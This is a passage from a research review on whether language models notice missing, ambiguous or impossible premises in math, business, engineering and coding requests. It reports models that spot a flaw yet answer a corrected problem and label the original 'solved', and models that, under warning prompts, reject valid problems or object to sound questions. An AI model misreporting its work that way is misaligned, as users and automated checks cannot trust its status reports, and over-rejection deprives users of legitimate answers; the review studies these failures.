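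*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) suggests that missing details are hard to detect because a request can look complete without them, whereas the wording of an ambiguous request gives a clue that it has more than one reading. Untested demand is probably even harder to detect, because the founder of the dog-walking app hasn't left out anything they know. None of these tests measures whether a model would notice that demand is untested.

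### Noticing the gap and solving the problem anyway

Mathematics gives researchers a cleaner test because they can prove that a problem is incomplete. For *Beyond Solving Math Quiz*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025) used DeepSeek-R1 to remove either a premise or the goal from complete problems. One original problem gives a bicycle's speed as 20 feet per minute and asks for it in inches per second. The version without the premise asks for the bicycle's speed but gives no information about the bicycle, and the version without the goal only states that a bicycle is travelling at 20 feet per minute. Three doctoral students checked about a tenth of the 1,311 incomplete problems and agreed in 95% of cases that they were incomplete.

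Huang and colleagues gave the problems to five reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they reply. The results below are the lowest and highest rates at which the models asked a question, across two sets of problems.

| Problem | Problem alone | Prompt invites questions |
|---|---|---|
| Missing premise | 19–34% | 44–56% |
| Missing goal | 3–35% | 35–58% |
| Complete | 0–4% | 0–8% |

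Models told incomplete problems from complete ones much better here than in Su and Cardie's study. With the invitation, Grok 3 mini asked questions on 56% of the easier problems that lacked a premise and on none of the complete ones, for a balanced accuracy of 78. Models still missed about half of the gaps with the invitation, but it roughly doubled the rate at which they asked about missing premises, so they must be able to detect many gaps that they pass over by default.

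Two of the models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 Plus, show their reasoning, so Huang and colleagues could examine the cases where a model should have asked and didn't. When a premise was missing, the model recognised the need to ask in between 19% and 28% of these transcripts. In one, it wrote that "the best approach here is to request more details" and drafted the question, but then replied with a solution. In about three quarters of the transcripts, the model tried to fill the gap by guessing or making assumptions, which Huang and colleagues take as a sign that it had noticed the gap. This may overestimate how often models noticed, since the model that graded the transcripts had been told what was missing and could mistake a lucky guess for awareness.

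They also tried an everyday question about how many 60-centimetre tiles someone needs for a living room 6 metres long. DeepSeek-R1 pointed out that the width was missing but gave 10 as its final answer, enough for a single row. Qwen3 assumed a square room and answered 100. Only o3-mini asked for the width instead of giving an answer.

The models failed differently when the goal was missing. They recognised the need to ask in only 1% to 5% of transcripts, and made up a goal in about 95% or more. One problem had lost everything except an instruction to solve it without a calculator. DeepSeek-R1 wrote that the question was about a triangle with corners at (1, 2), (4, 6) and (6, 3), and correctly calculated its area as 17/2. Other made-up goals were more sensible. When told that a regular hexagon divides into six equilateral triangles, each with a perimeter of 21 inches, it calculated the hexagon's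 perimeter, which was probably the original goal.

Models may treat the tired office worker who likes dogs in a similar way. The parallel is loose, because the maths problem had a real goal that somebody deleted, while the office worker has not yet formed one.

Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-8B-Base, on about 10,800 examples in which DeepSeek-R1 either asked about an incomplete problem or correctly solved a complete one. On the easier set, the fine-tuned model asked questions about 78% of the problems with a missing premise, 95% of those with a missing goal and 4% of the complete ones. It solved 73% of the complete problems, the same share as a version trained only on complete problems, so learning to ask did not make it worse at maths.

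When the training examples included DeepSeek-R1's reasoning as well as its replies, the model asked less often, on about 57% of problems with a missing premise and 63% of those with a missing goal. Huang and colleagues conclude that learning to reason at length may weaken the habit of asking. A version trained only on incomplete problems asked about every problem, complete or not, so it had learned to ask without learning to detect missing information. The main result may also partly reflect the model learning to recognise rewritten text, because DeepSeek-R1 had rewritten the incomplete problems while the complete ones kept their original wording.

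Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, argue more directly that reasoning models recognise such problems. They told five open models to reply "I don't know" if a maths problem lacked information, but on one set of unanswerable problems the models did so only 17% to 54% of the time. When the researchers interrupted the models partway through their working, the models could often explain what was wrong with a problem they went on to answer. However, the researchers asked them why the problem was unanswerable, which revealed that it was.

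### Looking inside the model

A model's *activations*, the numbers it computes as it processes a text, may contain information that doesn't appear in its answer. Researchers look for this information with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on the activations. They run several hundred labelled questions through the model, record the activations, and find a weighted sum of them that separates, for example, questions with false premises from sound ones. They then test whether the same weights work on new questions.

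A common score for probes is the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen question with a false premise as more suspect than a randomly chosen sound question. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. A probe that scores 0.7 ranks seven out of ten such pairs correctly.

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) used probes on five small open models to detect false premises in real questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The probes scored between 0.69 and 0.77. The paper reports that the models stayed near chance when asked directly whether a question rested on a false premise, and concludes that "the model represents a problem it will not report". That overstates the contrast, because Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.65 when asked directly, which is weak but better than chance. The probe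 also had the advantage of being trained on labelled questions of this kind, while the model had only a one-sentence instruction.

In a follow-up experiment, telling models to point out false assumptions made them object more often but didn't make them better at choosing when. Under an ordinary prompt, Llama-3.1-8B explicitly challenged none of 120 false premises. With the instruction, it challenged 74% of them, but also 57% of 120 sound questions. In one case, it wrongly objected that Neosporin is not an antibiotic. Qwen2.5-7B, given the same instruction, challenged sound questions slightly more often than faulty ones (78% against 76%).

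Results improved when only the questions flagged by the probe got that instruction. Llama then challenged 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound questions, so three quarters of its challenges were to false premises, up from 56%. The activations evidently contained some useful information about false premises that the model used poorly in its own replies.

A probe can't show that the model uses the information the probe detects, or even that this information concerns the premise, because the probe may be picking up the wording. In the same paper, probes scored at least 0.97 on a different collection of unanswerable questions, but a classifier given only which words each question contained scored 0.87. If a plan assumes demand that nobody has tested, a probe could at best flag that the assumption is unchecked.

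The same caution applies to *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025), which trained probes on AmbigQA that were over 90% accurate in three small models. All of the clear questions in this test were ambiguous ones with detail added, so a probe could do well by detecting the extra detail. For example, "the All-Star game 2018" became the NBA All-Star game in 2018. This weakens the comparison with the verdicts Su and Cardie obtained by asking, which seem far less accurate. *FinInteract* (2026) acknowledges the same weakness in its own analysis of ambiguous financial questions.

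Researchers can test whether a signal affects behaviour by changing the model's activations and seeing whether its reply changes, a technique called *steering*. Zhang and colleagues altered three of the thousands of values in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The model then declined to answer or asked for clarification on 52% of ambiguous AmbigQA questions that it had previously answered. But they calculated the change partly from questions the model had already declined, so they may have found a general tendency to decline. Their check on clear questions tested the probe, not the steering.

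Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, give a stronger demonstration using maths and code prompts that have no valid answer, such as asking for the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined. In models of up to 70 billion parameters, a single direction in the activations separated these prompts from answerable ones before the model had written anything. Pushing the activations along that direction made the models more likely to treat a prompt as invalid, and pushing them the opposite way made this less likely. Random directions had no such effect. The direction was almost unrelated to the one that governs refusals of harmful requests. Du and Hu conclude that the models have a usable signal that the trained refusal mechanism doesn't use. This is good evidence that models can detect a problem without acting on it, at least when the prompt itself contains everything needed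 to see that it is impossible.

But strengthening a signal may not be enough to make a model ask. *AmbiSteer* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images. On one set of ambiguous questions, Qwen3-VL asked for clarification 3% of the time with steering alone, 44% with a prompt alone, and 92% with both.

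## What happens when the request is for business advice?

In most of the experiments so far, somebody knew the missing fact. Business requests often leave out facts like this too, such as the budget. But a plan for a new product depends mostly on whether people will pay for it, which the user doesn't know before the launch. The assistant therefore has to suggest a way to find out, such as taking deposits.

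### What a test of demand is worth

Suppose a product costs £50,000 to build. It will bring in £200,000 if people want it and nothing if they don't, and the chance that they want it is 0.2. On average, building it at once is worth

0.2 × £200,000 − £50,000 = −£10,000

so the founder would do better to drop the idea. Now suppose an assistant writes an excellent plan, with sharper pricing and better marketing, that raises the payoff by 10%:

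0.2 × £220,000 − £50,000 = −£6,000

The plan has added £4,000 of value, but the product still isn't worth building. The plan would have to raise the payoff by 25% for the product to break even, because four times out of five there is no demand and the plan adds nothing.

Suppose the founder can instead spend £2,000 on a test of demand. The test comes out positive 90% of the time when demand exists (its *sensitivity*) and negative 80% of the time when there is none (its *specificity*). The founder builds only after a positive result.

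| Case | Chance | Gain or loss before the cost of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Demand, positive test | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | +£150,000 |
| Demand, negative test | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | £0 |
| No demand, positive test | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | −£50,000 |
| No demand, negative test | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | £0 |

0.18 × £150,000 − 0.16 × £50,000 − £2,000 = +£17,000

This test is mediocre, since almost half of its positive results are wrong. It still pays for itself because it stops the founder from building in 66 cases out of 100, and 64 of those products would have failed. The better plan adds £3,600 on average after a positive result, but nobody needs a plan in the other two thirds of cases.

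The same arithmetic shows why asking the user doesn't help. If founders with good ideas and founders with bad ones all answer "yes, people want this", the chance that the idea is good stays at 0.2. Asking friends is only a little more informative. If they say yes to 95% of good ideas and 80% of bad ones, a yes raises the chance to about 0.23. The founder needs 0.25 to break even, so the friends' answer shouldn't change the decision, even though it cost nothing.

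With these figures, testing first is the best choice only if the chance of demand is between about 8% and 69%. Above that range, the founder risks more by rejecting a good product than by building a bad one. AI tools have made software much cheaper to write, and if this product cost less than about £9,000 to build, the founder would do better to build it and see who buys. That is a reasonable objection to testing everything, but a weaker one when a business mainly needs staff, stock or a year of the founder's time.

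The founder's optimism also affects the result. Someone who puts the chance of demand at 0.8 will calculate that building at once is worth £110,000 and testing first only £104,000, so the test looks like a waste of money. An adviser who could correctly say that ideas like this usually fail would be very valuable at this point.

### Can a model judge demand when someone asks it to?

There is some evidence that models can predict demand for a product. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked models to predict how much money 30 American technology projects would raise on Kickstarter, a website where people pledge money towards products that are usually still in development. A Kickstarter campaign is therefore a kind of demand test.

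All the projects had launched after the models' training data ended and were still raising money, so the training data could not have included the outcomes. The models received summaries of about 500 words, without the project's name or the amount raised so far. For every pair of projects, in both orders, a model wrote an analysis and then predicted which would raise more. The researchers built a ranking from these 870 comparisons. Between them, 346 managers recruited online made the same comparisons, and three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 projects on paper while a camera recorded them. The researchers deposited all the predictions in a public archive before the campaigns closed.

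In the results below, a rank correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relation to the outcome.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 79% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.71 | 78% |
| Best of the three investors | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers, combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Worst of the three investors | 0.04 | 52% |

With only thirty projects, the gap between Gemini and the best investor could be chance (p = 0.063), but the evidence for a gap between Gemini and the managers is much stronger (p = 0.001). Not every model did well, and Anthropic's Claude models ranked near the bottom of those tested. When Csaszar and colleagues repeated the test with 26 other projects, the models' correlations were slightly lower but the pattern was similar. The managers seem to have spotted the big successes but ranked the rest poorly. Their top five projects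 raised 85% as much as the five that raised the most, compared with 50% for the best investor's top five.

Even so, it is hard to argue that assistants write launch plans for doubtful products because they have no information about which products are doubtful. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced, had some. But Csaszar and colleagues asked it for a prediction. They didn't test whether it would raise doubts when asked for a launch plan, which is what would matter to the founder in Leeds.

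A ranking also doesn't give a founder with one idea the probability they need. A model could correctly predict that one hopeless product will raise more than another without showing whether the probability for that founder's idea is above 0.25. An app idea also gives a forecaster less information than a Kickstarter campaign, which describes a specific product, a team and a list of risks. Csaszar and colleagues suggest using models for first-pass screening when an organisation has many proposals to compare. For a single founder, a forecast like this could correct an inflated starting estimate, but it could not replace the test.

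### Advice that barely depends on the company

The evidence on strategic advice is less encouraging. *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return* (Romasanta, Thomas and Levina, 2026), published by *Harvard Business Review* in March, reports a test of whether models change their recommendations to suit the company. The researchers gave seven models, including GPT-5 and versions of Claude, Gemini and Grok, a series of business situations and asked them to choose between two strategies. *Meet 'trendslop,' the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (Rogelberg, 2026) puts the number of simulations at 15,000.

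The choices covered seven tensions that managers commonly face. Should the company:

- explore new business or exploit what it already has?
- centralise or decentralise?
- plan for the short term or the long term?
- compete or collaborate?
- change radically or in small steps?
- make its product distinctive or sell a standard one cheaply?
- automate jobs or use technology to help the people who do them?

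On most of these, the models kept choosing the same side, favouring distinctive products over cheap ones, helping workers over replacing them, and the long term over the short term. The researchers varied the company, for example between a start-up and a conglomerate, and the prompt, sometimes asking for pros and cons first. According to the University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting*, a summary of the study, detailed company descriptions reduced the bias only modestly. Better prompts also had little effect. The models differed noticeably only on the first tension, where ChatGPT leaned towards exploring and others towards exploiting. Romasanta and colleagues call this "strategy trendslop", meaning advice based on management fashion rather than the company's situation.

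Uniform advice can still be right. If most companies do better with a distinctive product, a good consultant would also recommend one most of the time. No company acted on the models' advice, so there are no results to judge it by. Their preference for the long term is more worrying, because a business with six weeks of cash left needs advice on getting through those weeks. The models favored the long term even in situations where, according to the Duisburg-Essen summary, short-term measures may decide whether the company survives.

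Asking more questions won't stop assistants from offering premature solutions unless they also use the answers. If a model recommends a distinctive product to start-ups and conglomerates alike, asking which of the two the user runs only wastes the user's time.

The researchers told the model to pick one of two options, which is a good way to measure how little the context matters. But the model had no chance to reply "how much cash do you have?", so the experiment can't show whether it would have asked before answering. When the researchers didn't force a choice, models often recommended both strategies at once, which still isn't asking for more information. Romasanta and colleagues consider combining them risky because a company that tries to be both the cheapest and the most distinctive may end up as neither.

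Models can tell promising Kickstarter projects from weak ones, yet they give different companies the same advice. One possible reason, roughly the one Romasanta and colleagues give, is that business writers use "augmentation" and "differentiation" approvingly but warn about "commoditization". When a model compares two anonymous gadgets, it has no such cue and has to go by the descriptions. No one seems to have tested this explanation by putting the seven choices into neutral words.

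### What happened to businesses that took the advice

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment that measured how AI advice affected revenue and profit. The researchers recruited 640 small-business owners in Kenya through Facebook advertisements. The businesses included fast-food joints, poultry farms and shops that sell computer access and printing. The typical owner was 26, had a college degree and had been running the business for a year.

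Half the owners, chosen at random, got free use of a WhatsApp adviser that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The others got a standard business guide. Almost nobody seems to have used the guide, since only one of the 640 owners mentioned it when describing changes to their business. The researchers surveyed the owners four times over two months and combined their weekly and monthly revenue and profits into one index of performance.

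On average, access to the adviser had no detectable effect. The researchers had planned in advance to compare businesses that started above and below the median, and they found that the effect differed between them. Otis and colleagues gave these estimates in standard deviations of the index in their February 2024 draft.

| Businesses | Effect of the adviser | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
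| All | +0.05 | −0.06 to +0.16 |
| Below the median at the start | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
| Above the median at the start | +0.19 | −0.02 to +0.38 |

In money terms, the stronger businesses gained about 15% and the weaker ones lost about 8%. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports a loss of nearly 10% for the weaker businesses. The harm is better established than the benefit, because the interval for the stronger businesses includes zero.

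The same adviser helped stronger performers and hurt weaker ones, even though both groups asked similar questions, received similar advice and were about equally likely to change something as a result. The average owner received nearly two dozen suggestions, and the groups differed in which ones they carried out. Weaker performers were especially likely to cut prices or spend more on advertising, while stronger performers made changes that fitted their own business. One found another source of power for use during blackouts, and another began offering a new car-wash detergent that customers wanted. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Real AI Divide Isn't Who Uses It Most* also describes an owner who took the adviser's suggestion to stock gaming accessories in a cybercafe.

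A harmless-sounding tip such as cutting prices can be expensive. Suppose a food stall sells a meal for 100 shillings and spends 80 on ingredients. If the owner cuts the price to 90, the profit on each meal falls from 20 shillings to 10, and the stall has to sell twice as many meals to earn the same amount. Neither GPT-4 nor the owner can predict whether demand will double, but the owner could offer the lower price for a week and count the customers.

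Generic advice leaves the user with the hardest part of the work, deciding which suggestions fit the business. An owner who knows that customers come for the quick service will skip a suggestion to cut prices, but one who doesn't know why business is slow has no particular reason to skip it. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, warns that the people who most need help are often the least able to filter advice.

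This explanation is less certain than the result it explains. It comes from an exploratory analysis of chat logs and survey answers, and the researchers have already changed it once. Their February 2024 draft attributed the difference to weaker performers asking for help with harder tasks. The randomised comparison does not depend on either explanation.

The experiment also didn't test whether an adviser that asked questions first would have avoided the harm. The researchers told their adviser to answer every question with three to five practical suggestions, explaining the benefits of each and how to carry it out. They also gave it background on small Kenyan businesses, so that it would suggest an informal savings group rather than venture capital. That made the advice more relevant to Kenya, but not to a particular food stall. No group of owners had an adviser that asked about profit margins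 before suggesting a price cut, or that proposed a week's trial. These owners also had existing customers, and so at least some evidence of demand to help them judge the advice, while a founder with an untested idea has less to go on.

### When a finished plan looks like a finished business

A founder may also mistake the plan for progress. *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (Lu, Zhao and Zheng, 2026), a review of 112 articles, calls this an "illusion of venture readiness". In its example, an entrepreneur uses AI to produce a polished website and persuasive product descriptions before settling terms with suppliers or working out how to deliver orders. The venture looks ready, so the entrepreneur launches it before checking that the product suits the market. A website like that used to take months, or money for a designer, so having one was weak evidence that somebody had thought about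 the business. It is hardly evidence of that now that a founder can produce one with AI.

Lu and colleagues present this as a risk, but their evidence is mostly indirect. They cite interviews and experiments on related problems, such as a study by Krupp and colleagues (2024) in which people accepted more than half of an AI's incorrect solutions as correct. More relevantly, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026) found that detailed, coherent replies could impress entrepreneurs and reinforced what they already believed about their ideas. Lu and colleagues suspect that this makes founders less likely to look for outside evidence, such as customer feedback. A founder who asks why a sleep app for students will succeed is likely to get a list of reasons, which is one reason to ask more neutrally.

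Romero Lauro and colleagues (2026), also cited in the review, studied an AI tool that writes business plans for entrepreneurs. Its ease of use created a tension between getting instant results and thinking through the assumptions behind the business. Writing a plan by hand is slower, partly because the writer stops to notice when a number has no source. A founder who has to fill in "customers in month three" may realise that they have no idea. If a model fills in 140, the founder no longer sees that the answer is unknown.

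Kim and colleagues (2026) found that single-founder ventures became more common after ChatGPT's release, but their share of the highest-ranked products did not grow. The proportion of their launches that received no updates within twelve months rose. This could have happened without anyone mistaking a website for a business. More people may have been launching products that nobody wanted, or launching may have become easy enough to try on a whim, which may be sensible for a product that takes a weekend to build.

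Generative AI can also make experiments cheaper and let companies run several at once, as Santoro and colleagues (2026) found in a study of nine start-ups cited by Lu and colleagues. A website that gives a founder false confidence could also serve as a test, if the founder shows it to strangers before building the product and counts how many leave a deposit. An assistant can suggest this in a sentence or two, and whether it does makes a large difference.

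### Do founders do better if someone teaches them to test first?

People are not good at testing demand on their own initiative. *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) cites a large survey by Bennett and Chatterji (2023), which found that entrepreneurs often skip even the cheapest steps for finding out what an idea is worth. An assistant that goes straight to the launch plan therefore does what many of its users would have done anyway, but more quickly.

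Camuffo and colleagues tested whether training could change this. *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making* (2020) reports their first randomised trial, which involved 116 Italian start-ups. Both groups attended ten sessions on how to get feedback from the market and judge whether an idea was feasible. The researchers also taught one group to set out a theory of why their idea should succeed, derive hypotheses from it and test them rigorously, as scientists do.

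The control group had also been taught to seek feedback, so any difference between the groups came from how founders used it. For the dog-walking app, both groups received advice like "talk to some dog owners". A scientific version might be "if owners will trust strangers, at least five of the next hundred who see the offer will leave a £5 deposit, and if fewer than two do, I'll drop it". The founder has decided in advance what would count against the idea, which makes it harder to treat a few kind remarks as success. By the same reasoning, an assistant that adds "validate with customers" as the first step of a nine-month roadmap probably hasn't helped much.

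The 2024 paper combines this first trial with three more, in Milan, Turin and London, for a total of 759 firms. Founders with the scientific training were more likely to abandon their ideas. They were also more likely to make one or two radical changes, such as switching to a different kind of customer, and less likely to make none or more than two. Camuffo and colleagues also report that these founders' firms performed better. The estimates were similar across the four trials, which is reassuring because the first was small and came from a single programme.

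In the calculation above, almost all the value of the test comes from the products that the founder doesn't build. Camuffo and colleagues interpret the extra terminations as founders recognising weak ideas sooner and saving their resources for better ones. They can't check this for any individual firm, because nobody knows what an abandoned idea would have earned. Some abandoned ideas were presumably good. In the worked example, 2 of the 66 products that the founder drops would have succeeded, and a stricter test would reject more good products.

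No AI took part in these four trials. They are evidence that founders benefit from learning to test their assumptions, but an assistant might not be able to teach this in a chat. The founders chose to take a course and attended many sessions, while someone who types "write me a launch plan" hasn't asked to be taught.

Some of the same researchers have since built Aristotle, an AI system that they say guides users through forming, testing and refining a theory of how their strategy will create value, while leaving the decisions to them. *Beyond Black Boxes* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 976 managers who had already trained in this approach and now had to solve a strategic problem. Both Aristotle and a general-purpose AI made the managers more confident in their theories. The more experienced managers developed better theories without inflating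 their beliefs, much as the stronger businesses in Kenya gained more from the same advice. For the other managers, the added confidence is a doubtful benefit, because they had no customers to test their theories on during the exercise.

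## What happens when the request is technical?

Researchers can measure premature solutions more precisely in technical work, because a programmer can learn within seconds that code fails a test, while a founder may need months to learn that nobody wants a product. They remove a detail from a software request, let an assistant build the software, and run tests that depend on the missing detail. In engineering, they can also calculate whether a specification contradicts itself, and therefore whether the assistant should have objected.

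Test results still need careful interpretation. *TestJack* (2026), an audit of coding benchmarks, found underspecified prompts in 29 of the 113 tasks in a benchmark called DeepSWE. For two of these tasks, the audit generated a test that every model's program failed only because the test followed one of two coherent readings of the prompt. A test can also repeat the user's mistake. In the XY problem, for example, the three-character command works on report.pdf. Passing every test also doesn't show that there is demand for a program, since an app can calculate each dog walker's commission correctly and have no customers.

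### Problems with no possible answer

*Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tested 14 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One problem in each pair has an answer. The other, its flawed twin, is the same except for one changed value or statement that makes it physically impossible. A model can find this false premise without outside facts because the rest of the problem rules it out.

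There are five kinds of flaw: a beam carries more than its collapse load, a turbine disk spins faster than its burst speed, a disk stays tight on its shaft after a test that would have loosened it, a curved strip is too shallow to snap through as described, or a gauge reading contradicts the mechanics. Yang and Wang solved every problem with two independent numerical methods, which had to agree to one part in a million, and confirmed three of the five kinds of flaw with separate engineering software.

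In one gauge problem, a beam 7.8 metres long rests on a bed that can push it up but can't pull it down. It carries loads of 130 and 510 kilonewtons, placed 3.7 and 6.2 metres from its left end. Most of the load is on the right, so the left end lifts by 3.49 millimetres. A rough check by hand gives the same direction. The two loads balance at

(130 × 3.7 + 510 × 6.2) ÷ (130 + 510) = 5.7 metres

from the left. A perfectly stiff beam on such a bed lifts at one end if its load balances outside the middle third, which here runs from 2.6 to 5.2 metres. The valid problem gives a gauge reading of 3.49 millimetres upwards at the left end, and the flawed twin gives 2.84 millimetres downwards.

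The prompt did not warn that a problem might be flawed, and each reply had to include a status of "solved" or "cannot solve". GPT-6 Astra answered "cannot solve" and explained that the gauge reading contradicted the calculated uplift. Claude Haiku 4.5 built its answer on the false reading. Claude Fable 5.1 pointed out that the reading was inconsistent, set it aside, calculated the answer for a beam that lifts, and marked the problem "solved".

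Yang and Wang counted a reply as a rejection if it said "cannot solve" or withheld an answer. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 rejected all 30 flawed twins. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rejected 28, Fable 5.1 rejected 27 and Opus 5 rejected 23. Some older models rejected far fewer, with Opus 4.8 rejecting 7, Sonnet 5 rejecting 3 and Haiku 4.5 rejecting 2. Skill at mechanics doesn't fully explain the differences. GPT-5.5 rejected 28 flawed twins and Opus 4.8 only 7, even though GPT-5.5 solved fewer problems on a separate set of 25 valid ones (16 versus 19).

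Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 failed to reject a flawed twin a combined 12 times. All 12 replies mentioned the flaw, but 11 of them answered a corrected problem and reported the original as solved. DeepSeek-R1 did much the same when it pointed out that a room's width was missing and still gave a number of tiles. An engineer who read the whole reply would see the problem, but a program that read only the status would miss it. In five of the 11 replies, even a program that read the full structured answer would miss the correction, because it appeared only in the prose.

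The older models failed in other ways. In 14 of the 30 flawed twins, Sonnet 5 ran a check that should have revealed the flaw but drew the wrong conclusion. Opus 4.8 mentioned the flaw in 8 of its 23 misses, and in 5 of those it still gave numbers for the impossible situation. AI raters sorted the replies into these groups, and no human expert checked the sorting. Eight of the 12 misses by the newer models came from the beam-and-gauge problems, where ignoring one odd reading is fairly natural.

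### What a warning changed

On nine of the pairs, Yang and Wang also tried a prompt that told models to check for missing, contradictory or impossible data. It replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason. Every model that had missed a flaw rejected more of the flawed problems with this prompt, but five also rejected more of the valid ones.

The new status made a large difference even without the instruction to check. Yang and Wang retested four Claude models on the full set, offering "cannot solve" in one run and "flawed" in the other. Sonnet 5 reached a usage limit, so its results cover only 16 pairs.

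| Model | Flawed twins rejected, "cannot solve" offered | Flawed twins rejected, "flawed" offered | Valid twins solved, "cannot solve" offered | Valid twins solved, "flawed" offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 12 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

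The original choice of statuses may have caused some of the misses, because neither "solved" nor "cannot solve" describes a model that has solved a corrected version of the problem. But Opus 4.8 had not mentioned most of the flaws it missed, so the word "flawed" probably prompted it to check the problem as well as report more accurately.

The change also led three of the four models to solve fewer valid problems. Sonnet 5.5, which already rejected nearly everything it should, went from getting 26 pairs entirely right to 25. Opus 5's starting score was oddly low, since it had rejected 23, 26 and 29 flawed twins in three earlier runs with the same prompt. Yang and Wang could not tell whether the model had changed or its results vary that much.

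### Software requests with the details removed

A model can reject an impossible beam using the numbers it already has, but it may have to ask for a detail that a software request leaves out. In Laban and colleagues' experiment on split instructions, the simulated user eventually volunteered every fact. In the tests below, an agent that doesn't ask may never get the missing detail.

A *coding agent* is a language model that can search files, edit code and run programs over many steps. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou et al., 2025) tested six models as coding agents on 500 GitHub issues, which are reports of bugs or missing features in open-source projects. Human annotators had judged that each issue contained enough information to solve it. GPT-4o then reduced each issue to a vague summary. The agents received either the full issue, the summary alone, or the summary and the chance to question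 a simulated user who had the full issue.

Asking questions helped every model, raising success by up to 74% compared with having only the summary. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full issues, Claude Sonnet 3.5 about 80%, and Llama 3.1 70B only 54%. But the prompt in this condition told the agents that the user had hidden details and that they must ask for them. Without such a prompt, they almost never asked.

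In a second experiment, the agents chose whether to ask questions. Each received either a full issue or a summary. A neutral prompt said they could ask if anything was unclear, while a more forceful one said their success depended on having all the details. The results below show how often they asked in the first three turns.

| Model | Summary, neutral prompt | Full issue, neutral prompt | Summary, forceful prompt | Full issue, forceful prompt |
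|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 8% | 82% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% | 0% | 90% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% | 0% | 34% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% | 30% | 6% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 46% | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 became more selective under the forceful prompt. Llama asked twice as often but couldn't distinguish summaries from full issues, and DeepSeek-V2 almost stopped asking. These results are discouraging because the summaries were so vague that the gaps should have been easy to detect. All six models are now old, though, and the large difference between Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 4 under the neutral prompt suggests that newer ones may ask more readily.

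### A guess about the year 70

One issue concerned software that reads dates from the web, some of which have two-digit years. The existing code used a fixed cutoff, so 70 to 99 meant 1970 to 1999 and 00 to 69 meant 2000 to 2069. Qwen 3 Coder had only the summary. It reasoned that the cutoff was arbitrary and considered other conventions. One moves the cutoff to 69. Another uses a sliding window, for example by placing a date in the past if it would otherwise fall more than 50 years in the future. In 2026, the three rules give these results.

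| Rule | Year "69" | Year "70" | Year "80" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cutoff at 70 | 2069 | 1970 | 1980 |
| Fixed cutoff at 69 | 1969 | 1970 | 1980 |
| At most 50 years ahead | 2069 | 2070 | 1980 |

Suppose an agent silently assumes that the cutoff is off by one. It changes 70 to 69 and writes a test for the year 69, which passes. If the user wanted a sliding window, the code is now wrong about 69 as well as 70. Asking "Should the century depend on today's date?" would have exposed the assumption, because a yes rules out both fixed cutoffs and a no rules out the sliding window.

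Qwen 3 Coder guessed without asking, and its guess was correct. Vijayvargiya and colleagues warn that correct guesses like this may inflate its score on the summaries. A test can't distinguish a model that guessed from one that checked. An agent could have checked without asking the user by looking up the 50-year rule in the HTTP standard, which governs these dates.

Other gaps are harder to fill this way. In another issue, the summary described a method that failed when given bytes, although a similar method accepted them, but named neither. Claude Sonnet 4 asked which one failed, and the user answered `Header.fromstring`. The two Sonnet models usually explored the code first, then asked only about what they couldn't find there, averaging about four questions per issue. Qwen 3 Coder averaged six when a stricter prompt forced it to ask, and it searched again for the files to change even after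 the user had told it which they were. Llama asked vague questions, such as whether there were any known workarounds.

### How much newer agents recover by asking

Two tests from 2026 gave newer agents the chance to ask, with very different results.

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 tasks based on software jobs from the freelance site Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. The agent first questions a simulated client, with no set limit, then builds the software without further contact. The clients had already decided to pay for the work, so the tasks test whether the agent finds missing details, not whether it checks that anyone wants the software.

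*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) includes three to five gaps in each task, such as a missing value, an ambiguous requirement or two contradictory requirements. Many of the gaps become apparent only once the agent starts exploring the code or data. The agent can question a simulated person at any time, but must decide for itself when to ask.

The results below are percentages of tasks completed. HiL-Bench counts a task as completed if any of three attempts succeeds, and its figures here cover only software tasks.

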